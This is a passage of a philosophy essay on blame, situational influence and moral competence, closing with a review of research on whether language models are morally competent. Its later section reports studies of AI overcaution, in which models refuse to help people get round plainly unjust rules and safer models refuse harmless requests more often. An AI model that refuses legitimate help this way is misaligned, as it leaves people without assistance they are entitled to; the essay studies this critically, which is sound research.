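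He does not meet the second if he is kind to people near him, for example if he sits with a neighbour after her operation and stops for strangers who collapse in the street. His many failures all concern people far away, so they do not occur in the unlike situations that the test requires. They are also far from independent, because the same habit of throwing away letters may account for hundreds of them. Martin has a general capacity to respond to other people's needs, but we may doubt that he can respond when those people are far away.

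Other features of the situation could explain even that narrower failure. He never sees the people his money would help. He may not believe that it will reach them, and millions of others could give instead, so responsibility is more diffuse than in the seizure experiment. If any of these factors explains his indifference, he should become more generous when that factor is removed, for instance when someone he trusts has visited the place and can tell him what the money bought.

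Distance may affect people's judgement as well as their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in seven societies by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues, who found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they had happened long ago or far away. Because the study covered seven societies, the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one culture. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa disagreed, arguing that distance does not weaken moral judgements in this way when injustice is at stake. Judging a distant cruelty less harshly is also different from refusing to relieve distant suffering. But if a similar bias affects Martin, he may see nothing wrong with his record, and would fail the second test without feeling any conflict.

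This bias would be a fault in his ability to recognise moral reasons, unless distance really does make harm matter less, which is hard to believe. It would be a limitation even if everyone had it, just as difficulty hearing high notes would be, though we might be reluctant to call such a common fault a lack of competence.

To find out whether Martin lacks the ability to respond to people in need, we would need to change what he sees. Suppose his firm sends him to a flooded town for a week, and he comes home and gives away a month's salary. Perhaps he could always have responded to such people but had never had to look at them, or perhaps the visit gave him a new ability. If he was giving away his cash by the first evening, he more likely had the ability already, but if he gave nothing until after several visits and many conversations, it is more plausible that he was learning to care.

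## Is an agent to blame who could have acted well but was swayed by the situation?

Priya would stop blaming Daniel at once if she learned that he had spent those two weeks unconscious in hospital, because he would have been unable to ring her. If he had just been busy, she might blame him a little less, since he was less likely to ring but still able to. The woman who hurried past the man in the doorway has an excuse more like Daniel's deadline, and philosophers disagree about how much such an excuse reduces blame.

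### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Many philosophers think that people deserve blame only if they can respond to moral reasons. Susan Wolf argued for this in 1987 with the invented case of JoJo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. JoJo's father, an evil dictator, raises him to be the same kind of sadist. As an adult, JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects. Nobody forces him to, and he is glad to be someone who wants to do it. Wolf nevertheless thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his actions are wrong.

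R. Jay Wallace also bases this condition on fairness. Blame can harm people, and it seems unfair to impose that harm on someone for breaking rules he could not grasp.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a responsible agent acts from a psychological process that would respond to at least some reasons against the act. Someone under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it. Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process rather than the person because of an example from Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides on his own to do something, unaware that Black would have interfered with his thinking if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones could not have done anything else, but he still seems responsible because Black never interfered. The process that led Jones to act was his ordinary way of making decisions, which could have responded to other reasons if Black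 had left it alone.

The two parts of the process are *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require a person's receptivity to make sense as a whole. If someone thinks a ten-pound fare is a good enough reason to stay at home, he should think the same of a twenty-pound fare. He must also be receptive to some moral reasons, but need not be receptive to all of them. In an example from *Responsibility and Situationism* (Warmke, 2022), a woman can deserve praise for donating to starving children even though she would not see the needs of people with AIDS as an equally good reason to give.

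### Nelkin's challenge

People may lack the robust character traits that Doris doubts and still be able to act well, so his conclusion need not affect blame. Nelkin (2005), in *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism*, argued that the experiments matter to responsibility mainly because they make us wonder whether people regularly act with the capacities that responsibility requires. In a passage that Warmke quotes, she says that the participants seem to act for bad reasons, or at least not for good ones, and "seem stuck doing so".

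People often act for bad reasons without anyone doubting that they are responsible. Their responsibility may be in doubt, however, if they could not have acted for good ones. In *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, Nelkin (2011) later defended the view that we are responsible for an action if and only if we act with the ability to recognise good reasons and act for them. On this view, the woman is to blame for walking on only if she was able to stop for a good reason, such as that the man might be ill.

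Warmke describes three ways a situation might keep someone from acting well. It might keep her from noticing a fact, so that she never sees the man. It might keep her from recognising the fact as a reason, as when one of Milgram's volunteers hears the learner's pain but doesn't treat it as a reason to stop. Or it might keep her from acting on a reason she does recognise.

Being unaware of a fact is often an excuse, but it need not involve any loss of ability. If a metal screen had hidden the man, the woman would have been blameless, and her responsiveness to reasons would have been unimpaired. Hurry, unlike a screen, affects a person's own attention. Some of the seminary students who were late did not notice that the man might need help, though he was in plain view.

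Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that people are to blame for wrongs they commit in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did earlier while knowing it was wrong. Hardly any of the students who failed to notice would meet that condition, and few other people would either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this view can lead to scepticism about blame in general. Clarke thinks that the driver who missed the stop sign is to blame, and would say that the students may be to blame just for not using their ability to notice.

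### A fair opportunity

Brink thinks blame is fair only if the agent had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This requires *normative competence*, which is much the same as moral competence. It also requires *situational control*, which people lose when pressure leaves them no reasonable alternative. A man who drives a getaway car because a gang has threatened his daughter may be as competent as anyone, but he lacks situational control.

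Brink treats the blame someone deserves as the product of how wrong the act was and how responsible the agent was for it. If either is zero, the agent deserves no blame. If the woman was rushing to a patient who needed her more, she has a justification, and her act was not wrong. An excuse instead removes or reduces the agent's responsibility. Excuses can be partial because people can be more or less able to respond to reasons.

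Brink argues that the ordinary experiments threaten neither of his two requirements. Nobody coerced the seminary students, and Milgram's experimenter only made firm requests that volunteers could refuse. The results also show how people acted, which does not prove that they were unable to act better. To find out what someone could have done, Brink asks how she would have acted in slightly different circumstances, for example if she had had more time to think. We cannot observe this directly, so he uses other people's behaviour as evidence unless there is reason to think that her capacities are unusual. For example, when Milgram's volunteers had to hold the learner's hand to the plate, about half as many gave every shock as when the learner was in the next room.

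This is better evidence about people in general than about any one person. If everyone who would obey while touching the learner would also obey from the next room, about half of those who obeyed from the next room would have continued even while touching him. We can't tell whether the businessman who muttered "let's stop it" would have been among them.

### Which circumstances to hold fixed

Brink's method also faces what the philosopher Carolina Sartorio calls the *demarcation problem*, which is that we need a principled way to decide which features of a person's situation to vary. If we want to know whether someone could respond to a reason while she was in a hurry, it hardly helps to learn that she responds when she has time. But if we hold every feature of her situation fixed, we learn only what she actually did.

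According to Warmke, Manuel Vargas thinks the ability depends on the circumstances. On his view, the woman may be able to respond to a stranger's need on a quiet morning but not on a busy one, so we should look at how she acts on other busy mornings. In our invented situations, she formed the intention to help 55 per cent of the time overall, but only 12.5 per cent when she was late. She might therefore be responsible for walking past on a quiet morning but not on the morning of the meeting. Situational factors will excuse people more often on Vargas's view than on Fischer and Ravizza's.

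If rarely acting well in a situation meant that someone was unable to, this view would excuse a cashier who nearly always steals when he is alone with the till. As with the man on his way to dinner, we can tell whether he is unable or unwilling by varying the moral reason, this time keeping the situation the same. If he would leave the money alone on learning that it was a collection for a colleague's funeral, he can respond to moral reasons even when he is alone with the till.

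Warmke uses a similar test when he asks whether the seminary students would have walked past a man with an axe in his skull. Presumably they would have stopped, however late they were. But the case is too extreme to show that they were responsible for what they actually did. As Warmke points out, someone who washes her hands compulsively might stop at gunpoint, and we would still not hold her responsible for the washing.

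We should therefore consider only small changes, which Brink calls "familiar and modest". Suppose the woman, still ten minutes late, would have stopped if the man had groaned, or if another passer-by had asked whether he was all right. Then she came close to responding to the reason she actually had, and it seems fair to blame her for not doing so. If she would have stopped only on seeing an axe, hurry had greatly narrowed what she could respond to, and she deserves less blame. She could not use this excuse if she would also need to see an axe to stop on quiet mornings, because hurry would then have made no difference.

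### Soldiers

In 2007 Doris and Dominic Murphy argued that war can impair people's competence so widely that there should be a presumption in favour of excusing wartime wrongdoing. As Brink explains, some of the influences they cite begin long before any battle. Military training lowers soldiers' inhibitions about violence, discourages independent judgement, and often portrays the enemy as less than human. Other influences act at the time, such as noise, filth, exhaustion, grief for dead comrades and the diffusion of responsibility in a group. Doris and Murphy think these factors together cause "moral drift" and typically provide a full excuse.

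Imagine a soldier called Reed. During a gunfight at night, his sergeant shouts at him to shoot at a figure running from a house. He fires and kills a boy. Brink agrees with Doris and Murphy that such a soldier may have a full or partial excuse. Reed had about a second to decide, could barely see, and would have found it hard to question the order.

Two days later, Reed's platoon is resting in a village. His closest friend died in the gunfight. The sergeant orders Reed to shoot three unarmed villagers sitting against a wall, and Reed does. Brink calls this *warm combat*, in which soldiers who have been fighting do wrong away from the immediate battle. Brink's real examples are the killing of at least 400 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 and of 24 at Haditha in Iraq in 2005, both apparently in revenge for recent casualties. Doris and Murphy would extend the excuse to such cases,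 and even to the soldiers who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004.

Brink objects that they still defend a full excuse even though they admit that the grounds for one are weaker away from the battlefield. In the village, nobody is shooting at Reed, and he can see whom he is about to kill. He was also trained to spare civilians. Brink calls shooting unarmed people a *manifest illegality*, an act so plainly wrong that an order does not excuse it even in battle.

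Brink is a little too quick to say that the excusing factors have faded by then. Training does not wear off when the shooting stops, and Reed's grief may be worse after two days than it was during the fight. Both could make it much harder for him to refuse, which would support a partial excuse. Brink allows for this, and suggests that a court could reduce the sentence, or condemn what a soldier did without punishing him. But Reed could probably still see that the villagers were harmless, despite his grief and training. Most of Milgram's volunteers refused to continue once two others had refused. If Reed would also have refused had one other soldier lowered his rifle, he was able to respond to his reason to refuse.

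If the sergeant holds a pistol to Reed's head, Reed may still know that the killing is wrong, but he no longer has a reasonable alternative, so he lacks situational control. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, the test in such cases is whether a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist the threat. An order with no threat behind it would not usually meet that test.

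Doris and Murphy do not want atrocities to go unpunished, so they propose that military courts should punish even soldiers who have a full excuse. Brink finds this extraordinary, and it seems to be the weakest part of their position. If Reed had no fair chance to act well, punishing him might deter others, but it would be unfair to him.

### Blame without competence

Unlike everyone discussed so far, Matthew Talbert thinks that a person who cannot respond to moral reasons can still be to blame. He is one of the *attributionists*, who think that people are open to blame if what they do reflects their own attitudes to others, such as the belief that someone's pain does not matter, even if they could not have seen that these attitudes are wrong. Talbert and some other attributionists think blame is a kind of moral protest. One of JoJo's prisoners can object to being treated as if her suffering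 counted for nothing, and she has as much to object to whether or not he could have known better.

Doris and Murphy mention training that dehumanises the enemy as a reason to excuse soldiers. If this training has persuaded Reed that the villagers are vermin, Talbert would say that he kills them with contempt, which is a reason to blame him. Suppose another soldier shoots in tears because he can't bring himself to defy the sergeant. On Talbert's view, he may be less to blame than Reed because he shows less contempt. On Brink's view, he may be more to blame if he could still recognise that the order was wrong and refuse it, while training had destroyed Reed's ability to do so.

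An attributionist would ask what the woman's conduct showed about her regard for the man in the doorway. If it never occurred to her that he might be ill, walking past may have shown nothing bad about her attitude, however competent she was. But it would show a bad attitude if she failed to notice because she doesn't think people in doorways are worth a second look. If she suspected that he was ill and went to her meeting anyway, she cared too little about him, at least at that moment, and deserves some blame.

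Philosophers such as Neil Levy and David Shoemaker argue that someone who cannot understand moral norms may fail to respect other people, but cannot show the kind of disrespect that calls for blame. *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) discusses a man who injures someone out of malice, but whose serious mental illness left him no real opportunity to do otherwise. Brink and Nelkin think his victim may still have hard feelings, but that resentment is no longer appropriate once she learns how his illness affected him. In Gary Watson's terms, which they adopt, malice is enough for *attributability*, meaning that the act reflects the agent's will, but not for *accountability*, meaning that it is fair to hold the act against him and perhaps to punish him.

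The example is not decisive, because a serious mental illness may make us doubt that the malice was the man's own, and we have no such doubt about JoJo. But the distinction is useful in Reed's case. The villagers' families could reasonably condemn him without knowing what his training had done to his judgement, but it would be much harder to justify imprisoning him for something he could not recognise as wrong.

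### Possession or exercise?

Those who do require competence have to say whether an agent must only have it or must also use it. According to the dilemma Zhang raises, the first answer is useless in practice and the second conflicts with common sense.

Brink gives a strong reason to reject the second answer. All wrongdoers fail to use their capacities properly. If blame required using them properly, doing wrong would itself be an excuse, and nobody could ever be to blame.

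Exercising the competence still matters. Having it makes someone a candidate for blame, but whether she deserves any depends on what she does with it. We blame the woman for not using an ability she had. Similarly, a student can fail an exam only if she has enrolled for it, but whether she fails depends on her answers.

This answers most of Zhang's dilemma, but it is less convincing if people hardly ever use the ability. Warmke asks how many failures we should tolerate before we admit that the capacity is gone. He also imagines that someone secretly gives him a drug that makes him less attentive to other people for half an hour. In an ordinary sense he keeps all his usual capacities, yet the drug seems to excuse him. So general moral competence can't be enough to make an agent blameworthy. She also needs some ability to use it in her circumstances, as Vargas thinks, and we can test for that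 by modestly changing her reasons. Knowing that she has this ability is of some practical use, since it means that a groan or a passer-by's question would probably have been enough to make her stop.

Blame can also vary with how hard it was to act well. Warmke, who calls his position *pessimistic realism*, thinks that people generally remain responsible, but that situations often lead them to use their capacities badly or slightly narrow the range of reasons they can respond to. Knowing this should perhaps lead us to blame people less harshly and forgive them more readily. The woman would then be to blame, but less than someone who walked past with an hour to spare. By the same reasoning, the one late seminary student who stopped may deserve more credit than students who stopped when they had plenty of time.

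We can also look for an earlier moment when the agent had full use of her abilities. Philosophers call this *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we can blame him for drinking when he knew he would be driving. It would be unreasonable to trace the woman's failure to a second cup of coffee at breakfast, because she could not have foreseen the man in the doorway. But if she knew she ignores people whenever she is late, she had some reason to set off earlier. Tracing may also show that somebody else shares the blame. If Reed's commanders knew what exhaustion and grief do to soldiers and left a vengeful sergeant in charge, they deserve some of the blame for what happened in the village, even if Reed does too.

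### Luck in the situations people meet

The woman has a colleague who is just as competent and kind. The colleague was also late for the meeting and would also have walked past the man, but her bus stops on the other side of the building, so she has nothing to be ashamed of that evening. Thomas Nagel pointed out that this kind of luck, which philosophers call *circumstantial luck*, affects how we judge people morally.

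Zimmerman thinks such luck should make no difference to how much people are to blame. On his view, someone who never tries to kill anyone, but would willingly do so in the right circumstances, may be as blameworthy as an assassin. The colleague would then be as blameworthy as the woman. So would a great many people who never took part in Milgram's experiment but would have given every shock if they had. Critics such as Robert Hartman think this consequence counts heavily against the view. Levy instead concludes from the influence of luck that nobody deserves blame or praise more than anyone else.

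We can avoid both extremes by separating what someone has done from what she is like. The man in the doorway has a complaint against the woman because she left him there, which her colleague never did. But if the colleague was just as ready to walk past him, she is no better a person and would be wrong to feel superior.

Bad luck does not excuse the woman either. As Zimmerman says, nobody fully controls the situations she faces, but she can still be to blame for a decision she makes freely in one of them. On Brink's view, the woman had a fair opportunity to stop, and it does not matter that her colleague never needed one. Vargas would ask whether each woman could respond to a stranger's need when she was late. Perhaps neither could, though only one had the chance to find out. An attributionist could criticise both women for the same lack of concern, even though only one acted on it.

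Reed might say that most people who condemn him have never received such an order. If they would have obeyed it too, they have reason to be humble, but that does not make the killing less wrong or show that he was unable to refuse. Those who feel sure they would have refused have reason to doubt it, since everyone Milgram asked expected to stop well before the last switch.

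## Can an AI system give good moral answers without moral competence, or have competence and act badly?

When an adult acts badly, we usually assume that he has some ability to respond to moral reasons, and we ask why he did not use it. We cannot assume the same of a language model, which is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

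A model learns from text that includes sermons, advice columns and philosophy textbooks, so it might give a good answer to a moral question without moral competence, much as a tourist with a phrasebook can produce a good sentence without knowing the language. Or it might be able to tell good reasons from bad ones and still behave badly.

### Good outputs and good grounds

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in the journal *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, explains their two main terms. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

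These definitions are close to the ones we have been using, but Chomsky wanted to explain how people who know a language can speak it badly, whereas Haas and colleagues worry mainly about systems that perform well without competence. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, mentions studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. He objects to calling this moral expertise, because a system can give plausible advice without understanding it.

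Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide who receives a donated kidney, and the model agrees with the doctors on fifty past cases. This agreement is reassuring only if the model's answers depended on things like medical need. If they depended on which patient's name came first, and the sickest patient happened to be first in most of the fifty files, the model could make a serious mistake on the next case.

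### Three difficulties in testing

The first difficulty is that a model may imitate moral reasoning. Its training text probably includes the standard test questions and what experts have written about the answers. Models are also good at predicting what answer the questioner wants. Haas and colleagues therefore propose new questions designed to detect when a system relies on familiar patterns.

One of their examples involves artificial insemination within a family. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, describe two versions of a similar case. An infertile man's father agrees to help him and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic. The child in the second version will be the half-sibling of the man who raises it, which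 sounds alarming, but everyone knows and agrees. A system that only matched the story to others about incest might condemn both versions.

The form of a question can also change a model's answer. Haas and colleagues report that models sometimes gave one answer when they had to write a short reply and the opposite answer when they had to choose from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes older models whose apparent moral preferences changed when researchers altered only the labels in the question. A model may even answer differently when asked exactly the same question twice, so a single answer tells us little about its moral competence.

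The second difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and they affect one another. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. Here is how two invented models might do if we asked each of them about four versions of a lie many times over:

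| What the husband's lie conceals | Model A answers "wrong" | Model B answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| A gambling debt, on a Monday | 96% | 96% |
| A gambling debt, on a Tuesday | 95% | 70% |
| A surprise party, on a Monday | 5% | 80% |
| A surprise party, on a Tuesday | 4% | 50% |

The models look equally good if we test only the first version. But changing what the lie conceals moves Model A's answers by 91 percentage points on average, while changing the day moves them by 1 point. For Model B, the average shifts are 18 and 28 points. We applied the same kind of test to the shopper who boycotts sweatshops.

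Moore and Gottlieb's pair of cases is less informative in this respect, because sex, secrecy and consent all change together. If a model condemns only the first version, we cannot tell which of the three made the difference. However, testing every combination of details soon becomes impractical, since ten details with two settings each produce 1,024 versions. A detail that is irrelevant alone can also matter in combination with another. For example, the day would matter if the wife signed a joint mortgage on Tuesday.

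The third difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so people may disagree about which answers are appropriate. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues suggest that we may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and do not think a clever test can solve the problem. This also affects the other two difficulties, because testers have to decide which details are relevant before they can vary them.

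### Finding what matters in a case

Most researchers have tested models in simpler ways. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that tests should examine the quality of a model's reasoning as well as whether its verdict matches people's.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks:

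1. picking out the morally relevant features of a case
2. deciding how important each feature is
3. explaining why it matters
4. reaching an overall judgement
5. recognising what further information would help.

In one study, researchers gave 12 published cases to six models from 2024 and early 2025 (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task. GPT-4o did significantly better than the public on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse on any.

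Published cases are less confusing than real life, though. As Kilov and colleagues point out, their writers keep the details that matter, leave out the rest, and use words like "steal" that make it clear what is at stake. So in a second experiment the researchers used 12 new cases with less loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features.

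Kilov and colleagues report their results as scores, β, which measure how well a model did relative to the public. We can convert a score into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one:

P(judge prefers the model) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for picking out relevant features in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so the chance that a judge would prefer its answer to the human one fell from about 53 to 41 per cent. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not significantly worse than the public even on the new cases.

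The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case but used the first answer from each model. In the second experiment they added professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any task. Philosophers may have no special skill with everyday moral problems, or the judges may have been unable to recognise better reasoning, which would make their preferences doubtful evidence about the models too.

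The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both of these papers, has since become more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases in which his group asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added distracting material and asked again. The lists hardly changed, except for those of one very small model. This shows that the models were stable, but a model that overlooked a relevant feature, such as a child, in both versions would also count as stable. Other researchers have found that distracting emotional context can shift models' moral *judgements* by more than 30 per cent. Both results could be correct, since a model might list the same features each time but weigh them differently.

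### Writing the answer and writing the marking scheme

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) describes a larger test of reasoning. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 moral scenarios, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. Another model checks each answer against the criteria. Models met more than 80 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about reasoning logically. On this evidence, they are much better at giving acceptable advice than at justifying it.

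In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that the human experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models had to write an answer. If a friend asks whether to tell her sister about an affair, a good reply concentrates on a few points, and leaving out a dozen others does not prove you were unable to think of them. Nobody asked the experts to write answers, so we do not know how humans would have scored.

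Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the cases and checked how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Share of the experts' criteria that its own list covered | Score for its written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
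| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The first three were among the most capable models of 2025 and early 2026. Their results support Zhu and Lazar's main point, that a score of about 70 per cent for a written answer underestimates what a model can identify.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because they show small, much weaker models whose lists covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It seems at least as likely that the measure is too generous, because a long list of general points, such as the effects on everyone involved, will cover much of any expert's list. The small models did much worse at turning what they knew into an answer, which is closer to what people want from an adviser.

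Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the experts made, using cases that should have favoured the experts. The models had 2.26 times as many, but most of the difference came from advice about how to reason or present an answer, such as giving practical steps or admitting uncertainty. Counting only points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, the models had 1,448 and the experts 1,330, a difference of about 9 per cent.

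Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, and 44 per cent of the criteria for the public cases needed rewriting to meet that standard. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. This supports the claim that the original wording lowered the scores, but easier criteria would also raise the scores of models that lack moral competence. Two language models decided which criteria to rewrite and how, and it would be reasonable to want philosophers to check their decisions.

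Models from 2025 and 2026 seem able to recognise most of the moral considerations in a written case, but it is less clear how well they weigh them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot test whether an answer's recommendation follows from its reasoning. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that researchers reach different conclusions partly because they define moral competence differently.

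### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to do what those reasons support. He says someone can have either without the other. Moral competence, as we have used the term, includes both, so even a perfect score on MoReBench would establish only part of it. Lazar admits that his group has mostly studied the analytical part.

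He thinks *coherence* could help connect the two, because a system whose judgements do not fit together has no settled view to act on. His group tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the last. An invented ladder might run from saving one person's sight to saving seven people's. If a model prefers saving three people's sight to preserving a famous painting, it should prefer saving five people's sight to the painting at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, although they ordered the statements within a ladder correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Some of their inconsistency may have been due to chance, since the researchers made only 20 comparisons at each step. But a model can evidently rank outcomes correctly when it compares them directly and still fail to apply that ranking elsewhere.

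The clearest evidence of a gap between recognising a reason and acting on it comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which studied what models do when people ask for help breaking a rule. Suppose a landlord forbids children, and a couple expecting a baby ask how to keep him from finding out. They want help breaking a rule, but the rule deserves little respect.

The study used 1,290 cases of this kind. In some, the authority had no right to make the rule. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody had applied it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. Pattison and colleagues tried to include only obvious injustices. Control cases involved fair rules that people should follow. The study tested 18 model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.

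The models helped in 24.6 per cent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience and 4.2 per cent of the control cases, so they responded to the difference, but weakly. Even when Pattison and colleagues left out requests for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past security systems, the models failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the rest.

Pattison and colleagues also recorded whether each response examined what might be wrong with the rule. In the cases with defective rules, 57.5 per cent did. If recognising the problem led to action, these responses should have been much more likely to help. We calculate from the published percentages that about 26 per cent of them helped, compared with about 23 per cent of those that ignored the problem. These figures combine very different models, but they suggest that thinking about whether the rule was fair hardly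 changed what the models did.

This looks like the case of the man on the beach, who knew he should be helping his friend move house. But a response counted as examining the problem even if it concluded that the rule was fair. A model that reached that conclusion about the landlord would have made a mistake of judgement, and its refusal would follow from that judgement. Human reviewers also found that the model that classified the responses too readily classified them as examining the problem. The study therefore shows that models often discuss the relevant reason and refuse, but we cannot tell how often they refuse despite accepting it.

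A refusal isn't always a moral failure either. A reply that gave the couple sympathy, the address of a tenants' organisation and an explanation of how to complain would count as not helping. A model also has only one side of the story and cannot check it, so some caution is reasonable. But the couple may need somewhere to live before anyone hears their complaint, and a friend who knew the facts would probably tell them to keep the pram out of sight.

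### Is training to blame?

Lazar thinks that the refusals come from post-training rather than from a limit on the models' abilities. GPT-5.4 helped in 9.7 per cent of the cases with defective rules when it reasoned at length before answering, and in 9.9 per cent when it did not. If it refused because these cases are hard to work out, extra reasoning should have raised that rate. The differences between developers also point to training. Grok-4 helped in 58 per cent of those cases, while no version of GPT-5.4 helped in more than 11 per cent. Lazar suspects that the GPT models refuse so often because of the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave.

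Pattison and colleagues also cite earlier research on 32 models, in which safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often (a correlation of 0.89).

None of this tests Lazar's explanation directly, because nobody compared the same model before and after the training he blames. (The study includes a "GPT-5.4-base", but that is the finished model with its extended reasoning turned off.) Grok-4's results also support his explanation less than they first appear to. It helped with 33.5 per cent of the control cases too, so its developers may have made it more willing to break rules in general without making it much better at telling bad rules from good ones. If training were suppressing an ability to make this distinction, we would hope to see a model that helps the couple but refuses to help someone cheat a fair rule. Claude and Gemini came closest, but Pattison and colleagues say that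 no model did both well.

Pattison and colleagues gave the models only the person's request, with no background instructions. A researcher could learn more by adding one sentence saying that the model may help people get round plainly unjust rules. If the model then helped the couple but still refused in the control cases, it would have had the ability all along, as Daniel would have if he had gone straight to the phone when his wife mentioned Priya. If it helped more in both kinds of case, the sentence would only have made it more permissive. Lazar informally describes something similar. While looking for examples of unjust rules, he found that OpenAI's Codex simply refused, while Claude explained its reluctance and agreed once he had answered its concerns.

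Even if Lazar is right about the cause, the models may still lack practical competence. Everything a model does results from training, so we cannot treat post-training as an outside obstacle, like the packing around a glass. A person whose parents taught him never to question a rule might understand that a rule is unjust and still be unable to help anyone break it. We would not call him fully competent just because we knew how he came to be that way. A model's training merely masks its ability if a small change in the request or instructions would get it to respond to the injustice. If only retraining would do so, the model lacks the ability for now, although its developers may be able to add it easily.

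### When a failure counts

The dispute over MoReBench illustrates a general rule for comparing people and machines fairly. Failing a test is evidence that a person or machine lacks a capacity only if the test itself doesn't prevent success. For example, a child who speaks only Welsh would fail an arithmetic test written in Finnish even if she could do the arithmetic.

Language models often fail for similar reasons. In the research on changing labels, a small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, performed poorly partly because it could not follow the instructions consistently. The research group RIET Lab tested whether 12 leading models could apply a moral theory to a case step by step. It attributes much of the models' low scores to the answer format and how it had set the task.

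A similar rule applies to success, which is evidence of a capacity only if the test does not supply the answer. Kilov and colleagues' published cases left out everything irrelevant, so a model did not have to pick out the relevant details itself, and some of the cases may have been in its training data. The human equivalent is an exam on questions that the teacher went through the day before.

We should not excuse every failure this way, though. The test imposes the answer format, but irrelevant detail is part of every real moral problem. An adviser who notices that a child is in danger only when someone has summarised the case in five sentences lacks something important. Lazar makes a similar point about written cases in general, and his group has begun testing models on short first-person videos instead. According to Zhu and Lazar, models did far worse than people at judging what social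 norms required in an earlier test of this kind, though Lazar thinks some of its questions had no single right answer.

Fairness also means giving people the same test. Zhu and Lazar complain that we cannot interpret MoReBench scores without human scores. The refusal study has the same problem, because Pattison and colleagues did not ask any people to respond to the 1,290 requests. A cautious stranger, or a solicitor, might turn down many of them too. Lazar says he would like to know how many of the requests would get a helpful answer on an internet forum.

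### Should we call it competence at all?

Some people think all this testing is mistaken because a language model is not the sort of thing that can be morally competent. Handoko and colleagues designed a test of moral reasoning, but they write that such systems "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that attempts to understand ethics in computational terms are not based on a clear understanding of ethics in practice. On this view, we have to settle what moral competence is before we can ask whether AI could improve our morals.

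A common argument for this position is that a language model only predicts the next word. That describes how the model produces its answers but leaves open what the answers depend on. Predicting the next word of a good argument about the couple and their landlord may require keeping track of who would be harmed and why. The tests that Haas and colleagues propose are meant to show whether a particular model does this. May himself does not think current systems have moral competence, but he believes future ones might.

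Another argument is that nothing matters to a language model. We accepted earlier that competence must include some kind of caring. If caring means that moral reasons reliably affect what the system does, a model could have it, at least to some degree. If it means feeling something, a model that feels nothing is not competent, however well it behaves. Lazar points out that this bears on *sentimentalism*, the theory that moral judgement depends on feelings. A system without feelings that made good moral judgements might be a counterexample to that theory. But if its judgements depended on internal states that work much as emotions do in people, they might support the theory.

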